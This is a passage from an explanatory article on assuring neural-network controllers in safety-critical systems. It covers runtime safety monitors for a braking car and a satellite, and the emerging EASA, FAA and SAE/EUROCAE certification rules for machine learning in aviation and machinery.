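| 40 m | −5 m/s², full braking |

The monitor outputs the permitted command closest to the network's. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 60 metres, the monitor reduces it to 0. If the network commands braking at 3 m/s² at 50 metres, the monitor leaves the command unchanged.

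Passengers would prefer this to sudden full braking, and the early correction also leaves some room for error. Suppose the brakes achieve only 4 m/s² and the network never brakes by itself. A car that switches to full braking at 40 metres hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, while one that follows the barrier limits from 60 metres hits it at about 5 m/s. Neither is safe, because both rely on the wrong value of b.

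This barrier function was easy to find because the car has only two state variables and moves in a straight line. For more complicated plants, engineers may not know a suitable formula. As with Lyapunov functions, researchers can train another network to serve as h, but they then have to verify that network too, which again limits the method to plants with few state variables.

### How much performance is left?

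If the monitor hands over control for a share q of the time, the system's average performance is roughly

(1 − q) · (network's performance) + q · (backup's performance)

A network that uses 10% less fuel than the backup saves 8% overall if the backup is in control for a fifth of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because switching can reduce the saving and the monitor may intervene when the network would have saved the most fuel.

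The backup's performance can be poor. *High Reliability Engine Control Demonstrated for Aircraft Engines* describes engines whose control system switches to a safety mode when it detects a failed sensor, which typically degrades the engine's performance severely. The project used a neural network to validate the sensor readings, to try to keep the normal controller running during and after such a failure. The network helps to avoid the backup, but the engine then depends on the network to validate its sensor readings correctly.

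InnoCube's flights in late 2025 tested a learned controller under a monitor called the Safety Cage. The monitor never intervened during the seven turns, so it had no effect on pointing performance. However, with so few turns, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 35% per turn, at 95% confidence. The flights also didn't show whether the monitor would have worked in an emergency, since none occurred. Engineers usually have to provoke interventions to find out, as NASA did when it simulated a network commanding full nose-up.

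The cage would have reacted to excessive wheel speeds or rotation, but a slowly turning satellite could have pointed in completely the wrong direction without exceeding the cage's limits. That is acceptable if the mission only has to protect the satellite. If people depended on the pointing, the cage would also need a limit on pointing error and a backup able to point the satellite.

False alarms can reduce performance even when the network is working correctly. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will intervene about once every 2.8 hours. Requiring several alarms in a row makes false interventions rarer but adds to the delay, and each extra tenth of a second adds 2 metres to the distance the car needs.

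### When the monitor has to see

All the calculations for the car assumed that the distance to the obstacle was known. If that distance comes from the same camera network that steers the car, and the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will work as designed and still not trigger braking, because its input shows no obstacle. The Simplex proof covers any command the network might give, but not errors in measuring the plant.

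A separate radar or lidar sensor can help because it can measure the distance to a solid object without anyone having to define a pedestrian. The factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber switched off was a supervisor of this kind, and it prevented the Tempe collision in most of Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors. A real monitor has to distinguish a person from a plastic bag when the reflection is weak, and a designer who wants few false alarms may end up training another network to do that. An out-of-distribution detector can flag unfamiliar images, but the network may also miss a pedestrian in a familiar-looking street.

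Some dangers have no simple physical measure. A car that fails to recognise a stop sign may have nothing in front of it. A monitor could compare the camera's output with a map of known signs, but this would miss a temporary sign at roadworks. To find that sign, the monitor would have to recognise signs itself, a task the developers could not fully specify. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, lists as an open question the conditions under which a Simplex architecture cannot work for machine learning. Learned perception is a strong candidate for such a case, at least where no independent sensor measures the danger.

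The robot and light curtain from the 1990s show which advantages a monitor can preserve. A factory could install a neural network that recognises approaching people in camera images and keep the light curtain as its monitor. If the curtain stays where it was, the robot still stops whenever anything breaks a beam, so the network prevents no unnecessary stops. The factory could instead move the curtain closer to the robot and use the network to slow the robot for people further out. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the nearest point the robot can reach. Objects that pass outside that distance no longer stop production. The robot still stops for a cardboard box that falls inside it, as it does for a person, because the safety argument there does not rely on the network to tell them apart.

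## What do standards and regulators accept?

In late 2026, aviation authorities were prepared to consider neural networks with frozen weights for functions whose failure would do limited harm, but they had no agreed method for approving a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft. They express this limit in development assurance levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check each part of an aircraft. The last column of the table below applies the 3/p rule to the usual target for each level.

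| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual target per flight hour | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| C | A significant loss of safety margin or a much busier crew | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| D | A slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

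Engineers do not have to reach these figures by testing alone, and the targets cover equipment failures rather than design errors. Still, the difference in test time suggests why level C is a natural limit for now. A hundred systems on test could run the 300,000 hours for level C in about four months, but they would need 34 years for level B.

### Laws, guidance and standards

A binding rule states what a manufacturer must achieve. US law, for example, requires catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft that does not comply. Guidance describes a way of complying that the authority expects to accept, and the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from guidance. Industry committees write standards such as DO-178C, which have no legal force of their own. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine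 Learning Certification* that the FAA and its European counterpart both recognise DO-178C in their guidance as a means of compliance. A manufacturer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is good enough. Drafts of rules, guidance and standards are not binding.

### Europe's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decided to write general requirements before approving its first learned systems. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness". EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also not published a second proposal, which will apply the general specifications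 to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned that proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

EASA classifies a system by its authority as well as by the harm it could do. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is limiting criticality at first and not permitting learning during operation. Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) carried out before the system enters service, and no learned parts at level A or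 B. The reasons are limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which provides guidance that prepares for later rules. The proposal extends this guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and EASA asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Controllers trained in the same way as InnoCube's are therefore under discussion, but this does not mean that EASA is ready to certify them.

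Since nobody can trace a requirement to a weight, EASA asks developers to trace each version of a network back to its data and training runs. They have to define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, and test the network on separate data. They also have to give a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. For a finished network and n independent test inputs, one simple limit is

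true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

with 95% confidence. If the network errs on 1% of 10,000 test inputs, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Like the 3/p rule, this holds only if the test inputs match real use. A research project for EASA has been looking for practical ways to demonstrate such limits.

Developers must also show that the network performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the training computer. If they later change the onboard hardware, they have to work out which evidence they need to produce again.

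### The joint standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish aerospace standards in the US and Europe, are writing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The committee has existed since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only supervised learning with no adaptation in service. The first issue goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for functions that the safety analysis assigns to level A or B. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

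The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but on 27 October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Under the draft, developers group one or more trained models, with the processing of their inputs and outputs, into a "machine learning constituent". They write requirements for the whole unit, derive requirements for the data, train the model and verify the result. Programmers then implement the trained model under DO-178C as usual. A reviewer can therefore trace the code that multiplies and adds to a description of the network. The reviewer cannot trace the value of a particular weight to a purpose, but the draft does not require reviewers to understand individual weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues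 add that testers have to compare the installed network with the trained one in the complete software or system, because checking its components separately cannot show that the two match.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in 2024, is a plan, not a regulation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting, and the first approvals are to cover only learned systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap sets no limit on criticality and prescribes no type of training, but it starts with low-risk functions such as advisory tools at level D.

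The FAA wants to use existing rules wherever they work. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that, under certain assumptions, low-criticality networks with fixed weights can meet existing standards. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, however, states that safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

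In meetings with industry, the FAA named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements: agreement with the expected outputs in the data, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Applicants must then provide evidence that the installed system meets each requirement.

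| Difficulty | EASA's guidance and proposal | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | FAA's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readable structure | Records linking each network to its data and training; explanations for engineers and users; extra safeguards where these fall short | Requirements for the constituent as a whole; comparison of the installed and trained networks | Measured agreement and error of the installed network |
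| Uncertain response to faults and disturbed inputs | Tests with noisy and abnormal inputs; monitoring in service | Conventional analysis of random hardware faults; performance thresholds | Measured sensitivity; behaviour outside the operating domain |
| No complete specification | A defined operating domain, representative data and a limit on the error for new inputs | Validated requirements for performance and data | Requirements for the six characteristics; data covering all valid inputs |

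The draft standard treats processors and memory like any other hardware that can fail at random. It appears to give developers no credit for the old claim that neural networks survive damage.

### Cars and machinery

The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508, the standard that describes the safety bag, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. A committee has been preparing a third edition for several years. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, which divides AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it informs developers but contains no requirements. The two organisations have been developing its successor, the technical specification TS 22440.

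ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify its data, build an assurance argument and monitor the component in service. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian although every part works. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form ISO uses to publish before a full international standard is ready. Other industries look at these documents too. The overview of standards in *Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes both TR 5469 and PAS 8800.

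The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to become binding for factory machines in January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they are sold. This clearly covers components that keep learning, but it is less clear whether it covers those with frozen weights.

The AI Act would have added its own requirements for such components. In 2026 the EU moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk products, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, note that manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. In their hypothetical example,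 a forklift's emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

### A recommended cruising level

The clearest example of an accepted method comes from a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function for a first trial. The account by Cofer and his co-authors is partly the applicant's own, because Cofer works for Collins.

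Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions in which it should operate. It also explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, including the tools and settings, and provided test results for accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling new certification questions. The approval covers the method of showing compliance, and a product containing the network still has to go through certification.

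To apply the FAA's sensitivity requirement to this function, a developer might specify that adding 100 kilograms to a 60-tonne aircraft never changes the recommendation by more than one cruising level. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for as many test cases as the developers want. This makes the task easier to verify than recognising objects in camera images, much as the lookup table made ACAS Xu easier to verify.

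The network only gives advice, and the pilot decides. In controlled airspace, the crew also needs permission from air traffic control before changing altitude, and the aircraft's stall and terrain warnings don't depend on the recommendation. The worst result of a bad recommendation would therefore usually be wasted fuel. Even so, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements just because the network was a small part of a larger system.

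### Looking for other aircraft

A more ambitious system, by the Swiss company Daedalean, uses cameras to look for other aircraft and warn the pilot. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that the company was seeking joint approval at level C from the FAA and EASA for aeroplanes and helicopters. According to chief executive Bas Gouverneur, the developers train the network, verify it on a separate dataset and then lock it. They can install improved versions later, but the network does not learn in flight.

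Approval has taken longer than expected. Warwick wrote in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager then spoke of possible certification early in 2026, followed by continuous safety assessment in service. A limited search of aviation sources on 4 December 2026 found no confirmation of this approval and no approval of any learned function at level A or B.

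A pilot is a weaker safeguard against this camera system's errors than against a bad altitude recommendation. The pilot can reject a bad recommendation, but gets no warning if the system misses an aircraft. The pilot then has to spot the aircraft by looking outside, and may look less often after months of reliable warnings. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

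### Are the limits too strict?

In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, asks that learned systems face no higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. It also wants regulators to judge what a component does in the whole system instead of regulating the model. The European limits conflict with this because they cap neural networks at level C however much work developers do, while a conventional program can reach level A with enough work.

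EASA replies that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that the question is what additional evidence AI needs. SAE International and EUROCAE defend their draft's ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Both arguments are convincing for a network that reads camera images, but weaker for small networks like those for ACAS Xu, for which a verification program can supply proofs. A limit based on the available evidence would be fairer than a fixed level, but authorities would have to agree on what evidence is sufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B.

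The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems whose workings nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for onboard safety functions, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers.

### Process or behaviour?

The FAA has a different objection, that the draft standard emphasises how developers work more than how the finished network behaves. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 support this concern, since a reviewer who looked only at the process would have had to accept all of them or reject all of them.

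The committee can reply that its draft also requires performance thresholds and verification of the trained model, and that test results are hard to interpret without knowing the process. Suppose developers train 20 networks that each err on 1% of inputs, test them all on the same 1,000 inputs and report only the best result. If the networks err independently, the best one will typically make about five errors instead of the expected ten, so its reported error rate will be about half its true rate. A reviewer would need a record of all the training runs and tests to detect this.

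Reviewers need both kinds of evidence, and the disagreement matters most for conditions that no test covers. A complete process record can show that the developers searched carefully for rare situations, but not how the network will respond to a situation they missed. For conventional software at level A, regulators rely on process evidence for conditions that tests cannot cover, but EASA does not yet accept this approach for a neural network.
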